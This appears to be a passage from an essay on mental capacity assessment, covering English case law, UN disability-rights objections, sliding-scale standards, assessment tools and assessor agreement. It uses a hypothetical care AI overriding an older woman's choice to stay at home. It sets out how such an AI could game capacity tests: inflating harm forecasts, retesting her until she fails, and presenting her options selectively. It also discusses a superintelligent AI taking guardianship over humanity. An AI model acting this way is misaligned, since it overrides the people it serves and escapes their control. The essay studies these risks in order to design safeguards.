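The hospital trust asked the court to declare that C lacked capacity and to authorise treatment, with restraint if necessary. Her kidney specialist explained that forcing dialysis on her would mean sedating her until she was essentially unconscious. The trust accepted that C understood the relevant information, retained it and could communicate her decision. It argued only that she could not use or weigh that information.

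Two psychiatrists supported the trust. The hospital's own psychiatrist thought C had closed her mind to any future in which she recovered, and that her thinking about her prognosis was rigid and "black and white". A professor of psychiatry thought she could not consider alternative futures or put herself in her daughters' place. Both attributed this, with some hesitation, to a personality disorder. A third psychiatrist found her capable, but his report did not explain how he reached that conclusion. C's two elder daughters were sure she had thought it through. One of them wrote that her mother's idea of a tolerable life was different from other people's, but that this did not mean she lacked capacity.

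MacDonald decided that the trust had not proved its case. He went through weeks of medical notes and found that C had sometimes dismissed her prognosis outright but at other times had accepted it. "I know that I could get better," she told the third psychiatrist, and added that she didn't want it. Her doctors had also been less reassuring than the trust suggested. The day before one of the refusals that most worried the hospital's psychiatrist, another doctor had told her that nobody could predict how long recovery would take or how far it would go. Some of her seemingly rigid pessimism was therefore a fair reading of what she had heard.

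The most important point of law for a capacity check is MacDonald's distinction between being unable to weigh something and giving it no weight. A person must be able to bring the relevant information into her decision, but she decides how much it counts, if at all. C repeatedly gave other reasons: the pain and exhaustion of treatment, the prospect of lifelong dialysis, and her fear of growing old without the life she had enjoyed. The hospital's psychiatrist had wanted her to reach a "balanced, nuanced, used and weighed position". MacDonald was concerned that this set the test too high. He added that even if C had been unable to weigh her prognosis, he would have found it hard to say whether the cause was a disorder or just a stubborn and self-centred character.

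MacDonald called the case finely balanced and said several reasonable interpretations of the evidence were possible. A welfare-maximising AI would settle a close case like this by expected welfare. English judges recognise a weaker form of this tendency in themselves. MacDonald quotes one who warned that everyone involved with a vulnerable adult, including the judge, may feel drawn towards the more protective outcome, and another who warned against allowing "the tail of welfare to wag the dog of capacity".

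One of C's daughters testified that her mother answered professionals differently depending on whether she thought they were on her side, and did not think the hospital's psychiatrist was. An AI that has spent months urging Ruth to move may likewise get curt answers when it asks her to explain herself once more. If it relies on those answers, it will mistake her irritation for an inability to weigh information. MacDonald could check the psychiatrist's impression against what C had told her family, other doctors and a representative of the Official Solicitor, who acts for people in such cases, but Ruth's AI may have only its own impression to go on.

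The decision is still influential. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *A capacity masterclass from MacDonald J* reports that the judge updated his summary of the law in 2023, after a Supreme Court ruling on capacity.

### Do functional tests discriminate too?

The UN committee that monitors the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities rejects the functional approach as well as the status and outcome approaches. Its argument depends on separating mental capacity from legal capacity, though most capacity laws join the two. Mental capacity is a person's skill at making decisions, which varies between people and with circumstances. Legal capacity is the standing to hold rights and to have one's decisions count in law. The Committee reads the convention to mean that everyone has legal capacity and that no real or supposed weakness in decision-making can justify taking it away.

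The Committee makes two objections to functional tests in particular. The first is that assessors apply them in a discriminatory way to people with disabilities. The second is that assessors have to claim accurate knowledge of "the inner-workings of the human mind", and a person who fails then loses a basic right because of that claim. The Committee adds that what professionals find depends on their social and political setting, so mental capacity is not an objective, naturally occurring thing that they simply detect.

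It is easy to see why the English act is charged with discrimination, because it requires an impairment of the mind or brain. If two people reason equally badly about an operation, the surgeon may override only the one with the impairment. The Committee does not name the act, but *Mental Capacity Law Discussion Paper* (2014), by barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, takes the Committee to regard such laws as incompatible with the convention. The Law Commission had no occasion to answer this charge in its 1995 report, because the idea that capacity law might itself be discriminatory developed entirely afterwards, according to *Towards the Next Generation of Law* (2022).

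The Committee wants to replace capacity tests with support for people to make their own decisions. If serious efforts fail to establish what a person wants, others should act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences" rather than her best interests. This also applies in a crisis, and it includes a right to take risks and make mistakes.

Defenders of functional tests can answer the charge of discrimination with an argument that predates the general comment. In 2006 the lawyer John Dawson and the psychiatrist George Szmukler proposed replacing separate mental health laws with a single law for everyone, under which doctors could treat people against their will only if they lacked capacity, whether the illness was mental or physical. Under the Mental Health Act 1983, as the Law Commission's 1991 paper describes it, doctors could treat most detained patients for their mental disorder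 without consent. A detained patient who had capacity could therefore refuse chemotherapy but not, in many cases, antipsychotic drugs. Under Dawson and Szmukler's proposal she could refuse both. On this view, applying a functional test to everyone on the same terms ends the discrimination. Northern Ireland's bill took up the idea of a single law.

This deals with the special treatment of psychiatric patients, but not with all of the Committee's objections. A test that never mentions diagnosis will still find incapacity more often among people with dementia than among other people, and the Committee condemns rules that discriminate in effect as well as in purpose. Defenders of the test can answer that unequal results are unfair only if they don't reflect a relevant difference, and that being able to understand a decision is relevant to whether a person has made it. If a feverish man pulls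 out his drip because he thinks it is a snake, a nurse who respects his choice has not obviously treated him as an equal.

The Committee's alternative also requires somebody to make a judgment. Szmukler has since argued that a person's will, meaning her settled values and commitments, can conflict with her momentary preference, and that a capacity test helps people decide which to follow. An AI could exploit this distinction by calling Ruth's refusal a passing preference, just as it could exploit the distinction between her higher-order goals and her lapses from them. The Committee's own wording gives the AI less scope, because it allows interpretation only when nobody can determine what the person wants, and Ruth has said what she wants.

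The Committee's worry about reading minds applies at least as strongly to software that works from transcripts. A designer who shares it could close the loophole by giving the AI no exception for incapacity. The AI would then have to accept Ruth's refusal of medical help even when an infection had made her delirious, unless it could call in somebody with authority to decide. A designer who wants to keep the exception has good reason to start from a functional test, because a status test ignores what Ruth can do and an outcome test makes the result depend on the AI's forecast. But the functional test needs at least two of MacDonald's restrictions: the person is allowed to give a consideration no weight, and whoever asserts incapacity has to prove it.

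| Approach | Data needed | How an AI can exploit it | Who is wrongly caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | A reliable record of membership, such as a date of birth or a doctor's diagnosis; failing that, an inference from behaviour | Read ambiguous signs as membership, or steer the person towards a diagnosis | Capable members of the group, and outsiders who resemble them |
| Outcome | A forecast of the person's welfare under each option | Rely on its own forecast, which already favours the override | People with unusual values, and people whose welfare the AI has misjudged |
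| Functional | The person's own account of this decision, and a record of what others told her about it | Treat its predictions as facts she must accept, or record "gives no weight" as "cannot weigh" | Capable people who explain themselves badly, distrust the assessor or dispute its predictions |

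## Setting the bar: whether it should rise with the stakes

A functional test still needs a pass mark, because people can understand and weigh information to different degrees. Under the risk-related standard, also called the sliding scale, the pass mark rises with the harm the person's choice could cause. To count as having capacity, a patient would need much more ability when asking to come off a ventilator than when choosing between two similar antibiotics.

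The debate over whether the standard for capacity should rise with the stakes began in 1984 with the bioethicist James Drane. Berens and Kim (2022), in *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*, reviewed 41 works that argue for or against such a standard and found 22 in favour, including Feinberg's. Clinicians widely accept the standard, and English judges have often referred to it. In *Re T*, a case about refusing medical treatment, the court said, "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required."

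### The case for a moving bar

Drane starts from two mistakes an assessor can make: shutting a competent person out of a decision, and leaving an incompetent person to suffer the effects of a bad one. When little is at stake, the second mistake does little harm, so the bar can be low. When the patient may die, it does far more, and Drane would raise the bar to avoid it.

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock developed this view in *Deciding for Others* (1989). They thought a moving bar balanced people's self-determination and well-being better than a fixed one. A fixed bar high enough for life-and-death choices would stop many people from making harmless decisions for themselves. Buchanan and Brock also held that doctors' recommendations usually serve their patients' interests, so a doctor may presume that refusing one is against the patient's interest until something shows otherwise.

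Berens and Kim observe that most defenders never explain the balancing in detail. A simple version goes like this. Let p be the probability that a patient lacks capacity, H the harm of honouring her choice if she does lack it, and D the wrong of overriding her if she doesn't. Overriding her does less expected damage when

p > D / (D + H).

If D and H are both 10, the doctor should override the patient only if she is more likely than not to lack capacity, which matches the standard of proof in the 2005 act. If H is 90, a 10% chance of incapacity is enough, so the doctor would override her even if she were 85% likely to have capacity.

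This calculation changes how sure the doctor must be, but not how able the patient must be. Berens and Kim call the first kind of standard epistemic and the second substantive. The 22 supporters accept the substantive version, while another 12 works accept only the epistemic one.

### Capable of saying yes but not no

Suppose the woman with the gangrenous foot is slightly confused. Amputation carries a modest risk, but she will probably die without it. Under the substantive standard, she could therefore be capable of accepting the operation but incapable of refusing it, even though her grasp of the facts is the same. Her surgeons would then have no reason to ask her, because they would only accept her answer if she agreed.

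Eleven of the 41 works object to this asymmetry. The earliest critics included the philosopher Mark Wicclair and the team of psychiatrist Charles Culver and philosopher Bernard Gert. Wicclair also warned that people who favour paternalism would set the bar unattainably high for risky choices, and so low that anyone could pass when patients agreed with their doctors. He thought the standard made the rule against overriding competent patients meaningless, because doctors who may raise the bar whenever overriding seems justified can keep the rule without ever giving way to a patient.

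Culver and Gert wanted to separate whether the patient is able to decide from whether others should respect her decision, two questions that the standard merges. A climbing instructor might let a pupil try some moves a metre above a mat but forbid the same moves above a long drop. The pupil climbs equally well in both places, but the drop changes what the instructor should allow. On Culver and Gert's view, the instructor should say so openly instead of calling her a worse climber.

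Buchanan and Brock accepted the asymmetry as a consequence of their view. Brock later argued that consenting and refusing are different decisions because they result from different reasoning. That is hard to believe of Ruth, who compares her own house with supported housing and doesn't know which answer she will give until she has finished. Brock has a better reply to the charge that the rule is empty. He wrote that it would be empty if the only test for incompetence were whether other people thought it justified to override the patient's choice, but his test also depends on the patient's abilities.

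*Autonomy, Competence and Non-interference* defends risk-sensitive competence as a protection against paternalism. On its account, we assess competence to decide who has authority over a choice, in a way that lets people live by their own values. This helps explain why the two camps so often argue about different questions. In Berens and Kim's review, all 12 works that settle ability and authority in one step supported the substantive standard, and none of the 7 that use two steps did. Ruth's designers have built a one-step system, because their rule allows the AI to override her only if it finds that she lacks capacity. The capacity check is therefore the only place where the system can take the stakes into account.

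Some defenders give up the asymmetry but keep a role for risk. Den Hartogh allows that a refusal may be a reason to investigate capacity when consent would not be. But if the patient turns out to lack capacity, her consent would be invalid too. *Justifying risk-related standards of capacity via autonomy alone* (2021) also tries to avoid the asymmetry, by treating risk as a matter of evidence. It combines the standing assumption that patients have capacity with the standard of what a reasonable person would do. Roughly, a choice that few reasonable people would make casts doubt on the assumption, and the assessor then needs more evidence to keep it.

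### How a forecast moves the bar

Suppose the designers of Ruth's AI adopt the substantive standard and score ability from 0 to 1 and harm from 0 to 10:

required ability = 0.3 + 0.05 × predicted harm.

Ruth's ability is 0.70. The AI calculates the predicted harm of staying at home as 30 times the chance of a serious fall this year. It puts that chance at 20%, so the harm is 6, the bar is 0.60, and Ruth passes. A month later the AI revises the chance to 30%, which raises the harm to 9 and the bar to 0.75. Ruth now fails, although she understands the decision as well as before and only the AI's estimate of her welfare has changed.

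The revision may be honest. But if Ruth thinks her new handrail keeps the risk at 20%, she has capacity when her forecast sets the bar and not when the AI's does. To have the capacity to agree to move, which the AI thinks is harmless, she would need an ability of only 0.30.

Rearranging the formula shows what kind of test this is. A person fails when

predicted harm > 20 × ability − 6,

which for Ruth means any harm above 8. This is the outcome approach again, except that abler people may make worse choices before the AI overrides them. With harm capped at 10, anyone who scores 0.80 or more is safe whatever the AI predicts. Without the cap, the bar passes 1 once predicted harm exceeds 14, and then nobody can have capacity.

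The epistemic version gives the AI the same opening. A welfare-maximising AI that estimates the harm itself can override people on weaker evidence just by predicting more harm. With D at 10, raising H from 10 to 40 cuts the required probability of incapacity from 50% to 20%. Berens and Kim found no work that attacked the epistemic version, perhaps because a doctor's estimate of harm seems less open to abuse.

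Human assessors' findings also shift with their forecasts. For *Difficult Capacity Cases* (2022), Kane, Ruck Keene and colleagues interviewed 26 hospital psychiatrists in England, Scotland and New Zealand. One described a woman with anorexia and difficulty swallowing, whom another assessor had found incapable of deciding what to eat. A speech and language therapist then established that the risk of choking on certain foods was lower than people had thought, and the psychiatrist found the woman capable. The hospital had also made her mealtimes more flexible in the meantime, but the psychiatrist thought the new risk estimate mattered. In this case the new forecast favoured the patient and came from someone who was not assessing her capacity.

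### Applying a moving bar accurately

In *Ethical considerations for the use of artificial intelligence in medical decision-making capacity*, MacIntyre, Cockerill and colleagues (2023) assume the sliding scale is right and predict that AI will probably apply the changing threshold more accurately than a clinician. They don't test the prediction, and whether it is true depends on what "accurately" means.

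Software will apply a formula more consistently than a tired doctor. It may also forecast better, and people can check its forecasts against what happens. If an AI gives a thousand people a 30% chance of a serious fall, about 300 of them should fall. But even a good forecaster makes errors, and if the bar rises with predicted harm, those errors lead to errors about capacity. Suppose the correct harm figure for Ruth is 6, and the AI's estimates are typically off by 2 points (a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2). The estimate will then exceed 8 about 16% of the time, so roughly one in six people in Ruth's position would be judged to lack capacity even if the AI measured their abilities perfectly.

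Scoring a serious fall at 30 points depends on how bad a broken hip is compared with living among strangers, and people disagree about that. Raising the bar by 0.05 for each point of harm is a moral choice about how far to trade freedom for safety. Records of falls cannot establish either figure. MacIntyre and colleagues note that capacity assessment has no gold standard against which to check a finding, and that clinicians must assess decisions by the patient's values rather than the team's.

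Following that advice would change the harm figures a lot. In the dialysis case, the hospital would have scored C's refusal near the top of the scale, since it meant losing a life she could probably have recovered, but by her own values she was losing far less. An AI could use the patient's values to estimate harm, but it would first have to decide whether they were really hers or symptoms of an illness, which is much of what the capacity check is supposed to determine. The literature is divided on whose values should count. Of the 15 works in Berens and Kim's review that rely mainly on a shared or objective idea of well-being, 12 support the substantive standard, compared with 2 of the 6 that rely mainly on the patient's own.

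### If the gifted may override the average

In a 1979 essay about people with mild intellectual disabilities, the philosopher Daniel Wikler asked why average adults may take decisions away from them. If average adults may do this because they reason better, then gifted people could take decisions away from average adults on the same grounds, which few average adults would accept.

One answer is that capacity means having enough ability for the decision. If someone understands a lease well enough to sign it, a genius who understands it better gains no right to sign for them. On this view, an AI's superior ability is irrelevant. But Wikler pointed out that society decides how hard such tasks are. Average people have arranged leases and taxes so that average people can mostly cope with them. A society run by the gifted could make ordinary life too complicated for everybody else, who would then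 fall below the threshold without becoming any less able. An AI that drafts contracts could do the same, so the threshold protects people only if the AI must also keep decisions simple enough for them to understand. Section 3 of the 2005 act already requires explanations suited to the person.

If the bar rises with risk, an AI that out-reasons everyone could find people incapable without complicating their decisions. If it measures harm by how much worse a person's choice is than the best plan it can find, then as its planning improves, the measured harm of every refusal grows and the bar rises. Ruth could go from being judged capable to being judged incapable because the AI had found her a better flat.

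In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) describes how this could end with the whole human race under something like a conservatorship, in which a court puts a guardian in charge of someone's affairs. He imagines an AI that is far more intelligent than people and acts in their best interests. By this reasoning, the AI would be justified in taking control because people would make worse decisions than it does. Krook rejects this because he holds that no reward can make up for the harm of losing autonomy. He points to the singer Britney Spears, whose father controlled her money and daily schedule from 2008 to 2021 while she went on performing around the world.

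The analogy with conservatorships leaves out that a court is supposed to find that the person can't decide, not just that the guardian would decide better. Krook's AI compares only the quality of decisions, a comparison Wikler thought would let the gifted rule the average. Krook's claim about autonomy is also too strong to apply to everyone, since the feverish man with the drip surely gains more than he loses when a nurse stops him pulling it out. If the claim covers only people with capacity, it can't help a designer decide who has capacity.

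### Fixing the bar, the forecast or the procedure

The simplest remedy is a bar that stays the same whatever the stakes. If the designers set it at 0.60, Ruth passes regardless of what the AI predicts. Harder decisions can still require more ability. Wicclair thought this explained much of the appeal of the risk-related standard, though some dangerous choices are very simple. But 0.60 is hard to defend. Den Hartogh argues that opponents of the moving bar have never plausibly explained how much ability is enough.

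Alternatively, designers could keep the moving bar and have someone other than the AI set the harm estimates. A panel of clinicians and older people might give refusing supported housing after two falls a score of 5, which would put Ruth's bar at 0.55. The AI couldn't raise the score after she refused. But it would still decide how to classify her, and might record two stumbles as a pattern of serious falls. The panel's average may also be a poor estimate of the harm in her case, and the asymmetry between accepting and refusing would remain.

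A third remedy is to assess people more carefully when the stakes are high, without changing the bar. The psychiatrists Kane and colleagues interviewed disagreed about moving the bar, and some worried that moving it left patients having to prove their capacity. But they broadly agreed that greater risk calls for a more intensive assessment and more effort to support the patient.

The effect of this extra care depends on how the assessors' findings are combined. Suppose a high forecast of harm triggers a second assessment, and each assessor wrongly fails 5% of capable people, independently of the other. If one adverse finding is enough to override Ruth, the chance of a false finding rises to 9.75%. If both assessors must find that she lacks capacity, it falls to 0.25%, so an AI that exaggerated the danger would make it harder for itself to override her. But requiring both findings also leaves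 more people who do lack capacity unprotected. If each assessor independently recognises 90% of them, both will do so in only 81% of cases.

A fixed bar with extra care at high stakes is the safest of these arrangements for an AI that makes its own forecasts, but some people will die under it. A man with an ability of 0.65 who refuses treatment for a fatal infection passes a fixed bar of 0.60, while the moving bar would have required 0.80 at a harm of 10. Designers who can't accept his death could write a separate rule that lets someone override capable people in such cases. They would have to defend that rule as hard paternalism, but the AI would no longer have a reason to call him incapable.

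## Carrying out an assessment, and how often assessors disagree

Wherever designers set the threshold for capacity, somebody has to find out whether Ruth meets it. Doctors usually do this by talking with the patient, and a careful assessment follows much the same steps whatever the decision.

### The steps, with Ruth as the patient

The assessor needs a legitimate reason to doubt Ruth's capacity before testing it. Tunzi (2001), in *Can the Patient Decide?*, advises physicians to look more closely at patients whose mental state has changed abruptly, who refuse recommended treatment, who consent too hastily, or who have a known risk factor for impaired decisions. According to a guide for psychiatrists on MDedge, a medical news site, refusing treatment is the most common reason for a capacity evaluation.

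If refusal alone were enough to justify an assessment, Ruth's AI could test her whenever she blocked one of its plans. A safer trigger is something that would raise the same doubt even if she had agreed to move, such as paying the gas bill three times in one week when she has always been careful with money. Testing her without good reason can also cause distress. *Reliability of mental capacity assessments in psychiatric in-patients* (Cairns, Maddock and colleagues, 2005) reports that some patients who clearly had capacity found the interview demeaning.

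The assessor then states the exact decision Ruth faces, which is whether to move into this supported housing now. Whether she can look after herself is a separate question. Pope gives the example of a patient with a broken leg who can decide to go home but cannot care for himself there, and he treats this difference as a reason to provide help.

Next, Ruth needs the relevant information: what the flat is like, what it costs, whether she could come back, how likely another fall is, and what help she could have at home instead. The AI should present its prediction about falls as a prediction and explain where it comes from.

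Ruth may also need help understanding this. MacIntyre and colleagues list failures of communication among the most common reasons people are found to lack capacity. Pope recommends that assessors consider poor hearing or sight, side effects of drugs, isolation, and the times of day when medication or tiredness makes someone worse. Ruth's assessor might talk to her after breakfast, with her hearing aids in and a large-print summary on the table. The summary matters because some patients in Cairns and colleagues' study had to concentrate so hard on the spoken information that the interview may have tested their memory instead of their understanding. Earlier studies had found that an information sheet significantly improved some people's capacity.

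Only then does the assessor ask about the four abilities. The answers below are invented.

| Ability | Question for Ruth | Would not count against her | Could count against her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | What would change if you moved? | "I'd have a smaller flat and someone to call at night. I forget the price, but it's on the sheet." | After several simple explanations: "It's a hotel. I'll be home on Sunday." |
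| Appreciation | What could happen to you if you stay here? | "I could fall again and lie there all night. I think the handrail makes that less likely than you do." | "Nothing. It was the woman next door who fell." |
| Reasoning | Why is staying better for you? | "I'd rather take my chances in my own kitchen than live among strangers." | "I hate being alone and I want people around me all day, so I'm staying," with no further explanation when asked |
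| Expressing a choice | What have you decided? | "I'm staying. Ask me again if I have another fall." | Yes, then no, then yes again, within a few minutes |

The assessor should ask another question before counting an answer in the last column as a failure, because Ruth may have misheard or may be joking. She may also refuse to answer, and MacIntyre and colleagues warn against automatically treating a refusal to engage as incapacity.

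The assessor then judges whether Ruth's abilities are good enough for this decision, starting by assuming they are. The record should contain the questions, her answers in her own words, the help she received, and the reason for the conclusion, so that somebody else can check it. If the AI finds that she lacks capacity, it should have to set a date and reassess her then, but if she passes, it should need a new reason to test her again. Otherwise it could keep testing her until she failed.

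### Structured interviews

The MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, or MacCAT-T, is a semi-structured interview built around the four abilities. The clinician first looks up the patient's diagnosis and recommended treatment, then explains them, asks the patient to put them in her own words, and has her compare the treatment with an alternative. The patient can score up to 6 points for understanding, 4 for appreciation, 8 for reasoning and 2 for expressing a choice. The interviews in Cairns and colleagues' study took about 20 minutes.

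*Assisted dying requests from people in detention*, a literature review, describes the MacCAT-T as highly reliable but criticises it for measuring all four abilities mainly through cognitive and intellectual skills, leaving little room for emotion as a sensible guide to a decision. This could matter to Ruth, because she earns reasoning points by naming consequences and comparing options, and "it's my home" does neither very well.

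The Aid to Capacity Evaluation, or ACE, takes around 10 to 20 minutes and is based on the decision the patient actually faces. The clinician checks whether she understands her medical problem, the proposed treatment, the alternatives, the option of refusing, and the likely consequences of accepting and of refusing. The seventh item is whether depression or psychosis is affecting her decision. The clinician marks each item yes, no or unsure, then gives an overall rating from definitely capable to definitely incapable. Sessums and Zembrzuska (2011), in *Does This Patient Have Medical Decision-Making Capacity?*, judged the ACE the best instrument available to physicians. The ACE is free and comes with a training module.

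Neither tool has a score at which a patient automatically passes, because a patient can have a high total despite lacking an ability the decision requires. The man who believes a magical forcefield protects him from pneumonia could score 16 out of 20 on the MacCAT-T, with full marks for everything except appreciation, and still lack capacity to refuse antibiotics. Harder decisions also demand more ability, so no single pass mark would suit them all.

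Researchers who set cut-offs get different results depending on how they choose them. *Assessing the Competence of Persons With Alzheimer's Disease in Providing Informed Consent* tried two methods on the same 37 patients, who were deciding whether to take part in research. Thirty-one patients fell short on at least one ability when the cut-offs came from healthy people's scores, but only 23 did when they came from expert judgment, so at least eight people's results depended on the method alone. Kim (2005) pointed out in *When Does Decisional Impairment Become Decisional Incompetence?* that most capacity research had measured people's abilities without working out how to classify them as competent or incompetent.

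A designer who wanted to give Ruth's AI one of these tools would also have to adapt it, because both are about medical treatment. The newest systematic review, *Assessment of decisional capacity* (July 2025), screened 4,684 titles and abstracts for instruments that had appeared since 2018. It examined whether such instruments would suit requests for assisted suicide, and excluded any meant for children or for non-medical decisions, which would include moving house.

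### How far assessors agree

The most discouraging evidence comes from *Consistency of physician judgments of capacity to consent in mild Alzheimer's disease* (1997), in which five physicians experienced in assessing dementia patients watched videotapes of 45 older people answering a standard set of questions. The physicians did not know which 16 were healthy and which 29 had mild Alzheimer's disease. They agreed about capacity 98% of the time for the healthy people but only 56% of the time for the patients. Because they all watched the same tapes, differences between interviews cannot explain the disagreement.

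Two people who guess will also agree quite often, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the patients with Alzheimer's disease, kappa was 0.14, which was not significantly different from zero. Seven of the ten pairs of physicians disagreed significantly.

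Cairns and colleagues got a much better result on psychiatric wards at the Maudsley Hospital in London. Two interviewers separately saw 55 newly admitted patients, one to seven days apart, and judged whether each had capacity to decide about treatment. Both used the MacCAT-T together with a clinical interview, and neither knew the other's judgment. One found that 24 patients lacked capacity and the other 25, and they agreed about 91% of the patients. Chance alone would have produced agreement of about 51%, so

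κ = (0.91 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.82.

These counts imply that both interviewers found 22 patients incapable and disagreed about five others. They therefore disagreed about nearly one in five of the 27 patients whom at least one of them found incapable. The capacity of some of those five may have changed between interviews.

Differences between the patients probably explain part of the contrast between the two studies. People with mild Alzheimer's disease are often close to the borderline, while an acute psychiatric ward also admits many people who are clearly on one side of it. The London interviewers could also ask follow-up questions and knew the patients' histories. But 0.82 is probably higher than ordinary practice achieves. Fewer than half of the 127 patients the researchers approached completed both interviews, and staff had ruled out ten as too disturbed to take part or unable to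 agree to it. Agreement between the interviewers and the ward teams was lower, with a kappa of 0.51.

Few doctors use a structured interview. Karneboge, von Boehn and Haberstroh (2025) report in *Standardization of criteria in MacCAT-T and MacCAT-CR for monoclonal anti–beta-amyloid antibodies* that 4% of psychiatrists use tools like the MacCAT-T. *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent* (2024) reports significant variation among five specialists, including a psychiatrist, a geriatrician and an anaesthetist, when they relied on clinical judgment alone. *Medical Decision-Making Capacity in Early-Stage Alzheimer Patients* (2026) reports that there is still no standard procedure for early Alzheimer's disease and that physicians may differ widely.

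Assessors agree more easily about scores than about capacity. In *The Greek version of the MacArthur competence assessment tool for treatment*, three psychiatrists scored 39 inpatients almost identically on all four abilities. Cairns and colleagues' study helps explain why people who agree about what a patient said can still disagree about her capacity. Four senior clinicians read interview transcripts and then met the interviewers to discuss the cases that had divided them. The lenient readers accepted some good reasoning that was broadly consistent with the final decision, while the strict readers failed a patient for anything beyond trivial inconsistency. They split in the same way over patients who recognised their illness at some points and denied it at others. The group thought it sensible to demand more of patients when the stakes were higher, but still could not agree about two patients.

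Suppose Ruth, annoyed, says "I never fall" but ten minutes later describes both her falls in detail. A lenient reader would pass her, but a strict one might not.

The transcript results are also relevant to any system that works from text. When the senior clinicians had only a transcript, their average agreement with the interviewer was 0.60. It rose to 0.84 for the second set of transcripts, which came with a summary of about 200 words giving the reason for admission, earlier contact with psychiatric services and any risk of harm. Cairns and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the extra information, though practice may have helped. Readers who are told that a patient is dangerous or has been admitted many times could also all lean towards the same conclusion, which would raise agreement whether or not the conclusion was right.

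### Incapacity that doctors miss

Studies in general hospitals find that doctors' mistakes are mostly failures to notice incapacity, which a designer could not correct by requiring a higher standard of proof for finding it. Science News' *Medical Decisions in Question* describes a 2004 study by the psychiatrist Matthew Hotopf and colleagues, who considered 302 consecutive patients at a London hospital, most admitted with acute heart, lung or neurological disorders. Seventy-two had cognitive problems too severe for an interview, and 71 refused or spoke no English. The researchers interviewed the other 159 and found that 50 lacked capacity. The patients' own doctors had identified only 12 people as incapable.

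Of the 109 patients the researchers found capable, doctors had marked none as incapable. That is reassuring, though with only 109 patients the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. Hotopf was most troubled that the incapable patients tended to trust doctors who had not noticed the problem. When a patient goes along with treatment, nobody has an obvious reason to check their capacity.

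Sessums and Zembrzuska's review of 43 studies found that about 26% of medical inpatients lacked capacity, compared with 2.8% of healthy older people. Clinicians recognised only 42% of the patients who lacked it. When they did find incapacity, they were usually right. They were 7.9 times as likely to find it in a patient who lacked capacity as in one who had it (a positive likelihood ratio of 7.9). This implies that they wrongly found incapacity in about 5% of capable patients (42% divided by 7.9).

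The reliability of a finding of incapacity therefore depends on who is assessed. With these figures, about 74% of such findings would be correct among medical inpatients. If clinicians were equally accurate with healthy older people, fewer than one in five would be correct, because so few people in that group lack capacity. Ruth lives at home and manages her own affairs, so if an AI routinely assessed people like her, most of its findings of incapacity would probably be false. This is another reason to require good grounds before assessing anyone.

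*Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment* (Fassassi, Bianchi and colleagues, 2009) reports the same problem among 195 patients on a medical ward in Lausanne. The study set aside 38 who were unconscious or severely impaired. A senior psychiatrist found that 14 of the rest lacked capacity. The published percentages imply that experienced clinicians identified 8 of the 14, but also judged 5 people incapable whom the psychiatrist considered capable. A questionnaire did worse, correctly flagging 5 patients and wrongly flagging 12.

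### When assessors dislike the answer

Doctors can miss incapacity in patients who agree to treatment and still be too ready to find it in patients who refuse. When Cairns and colleagues discussed their disagreements, they concluded that they were probably biased towards finding capacity in patients who accepted treatment, the apparently correct choice. They did not measure the size of this bias. A welfare-maximising AI would show the same bias in close cases, but these researchers had no stake in the patients' treatment.

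Assessors also bring their own values. MacIntyre and colleagues cite a survey that compared physicians' values with the standards they applied. Physicians who gave particular importance to achievement, power over resources or saving face were more likely to require greater ability for riskier interventions. Those who emphasised following rules, or concern for everyone, more often applied the same standard regardless of risk. About a quarter of respondents did not recognise that their values affected their evaluations. The survey suggests that the standard a patient must meet can depend partly on who her doctor is, though it does not show which physicians judged patients more accurately.

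Bias can enter before the assessment starts. According to MacIntyre and colleagues, research by Garrett and others in 2023 found that doctors were more likely to request formal capacity evaluations for patients from racial minorities. Two of MacIntyre's co-authors also worked on that research. They suggest this may be partly because physicians overestimate how well patients, especially Black patients, understand medical information, and so explain too little. Even if the evaluators had no racial bias, a group they tested twice as often would receive about twice as many false findings.

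The clearest judicial warning about the wish to protect people comes from *CC v KK* (2012), a Court of Protection case about a woman in much the same position as Ruth. KK was 82 and had Parkinson's disease and vascular dementia. She lived in a nursing home and wanted to go back to her bungalow. The professionals thought she lacked capacity to decide where to live, but the judge, Jonathan Baker, disagreed.

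Baker saw a danger that professionals and judges would confuse whether a person can decide with what would be best for her. They might then fault her for caring more about the emotional security of her own home than the physical safety of a nursing home. He also criticised the local authority for not giving KK a detailed account of the care she could have at home. She could hardly show that she could weigh an option nobody had properly described to her. Ruth's AI could cause the same problem by describing the supported housing at length and not mentioning that a carer could visit her every morning.

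### Why automation does not settle the matter

Engineers can check many kinds of software against what later happens, but they can't check software that judges capacity this way, because no later event reveals whether Ruth had capacity on a particular morning. If she stays at home and falls, she may have taken a risk she understood. Cairns and colleagues say their study could not establish whether the judgments were valid, only how far assessors agreed. Studies that report accuracy generally treat an expert's opinion as the correct answer, so a high score shows that software agrees with experts.

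Adding more experts helps with random mistakes. But if five assessors split three to two, a majority vote turns real uncertainty into a confident label. If all five are more likely to find capacity in people who agree with them, the vote will preserve that bias. Karneboge and colleagues report that assessors tend to underestimate capacity in people with Alzheimer's disease and overestimate it in people with milder cognitive impairment. A model trained on such judgments could learn both mistakes.

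Hospital records would mislead a model even if every assessor were perfect. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 50 refuse treatment and 950 accept it, and 26% of each group lack capacity. Doctors assess everyone who refuses but only a tenth of those who accept. The records therefore show incapacity in 13 of the 50 who refused (26%) and in about 25 of the 950 who accepted (2.6%). A model that counts unassessed patients as capable will learn that incapacity is ten times as likely among patients who refuse, although the true rate is the same in both groups.

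Engineers could remove that error by assessing a random sample of patients, regardless of what the patients had chosen, but they would still have to rely on human judgments of the people in the sample. Software could check whether an assessor had a reason to begin, described every option and recorded the person's own words. It could do this without those judgments and without deciding whether the person has capacity.

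## Minors and people with dementia

Assessors disagree most about people near the borderline of capacity, and many of those people are children or have dementia. Children gain the four abilities over years, and people with dementia usually lose them over years. An assessor must presume that an adult with dementia has capacity until somebody shows otherwise. Hein, De Vries and colleagues point out in *Informed consent instead of assent is appropriate in children* (2015) that most jurisdictions presume that a child lacks capacity.

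### Gillick and the age line

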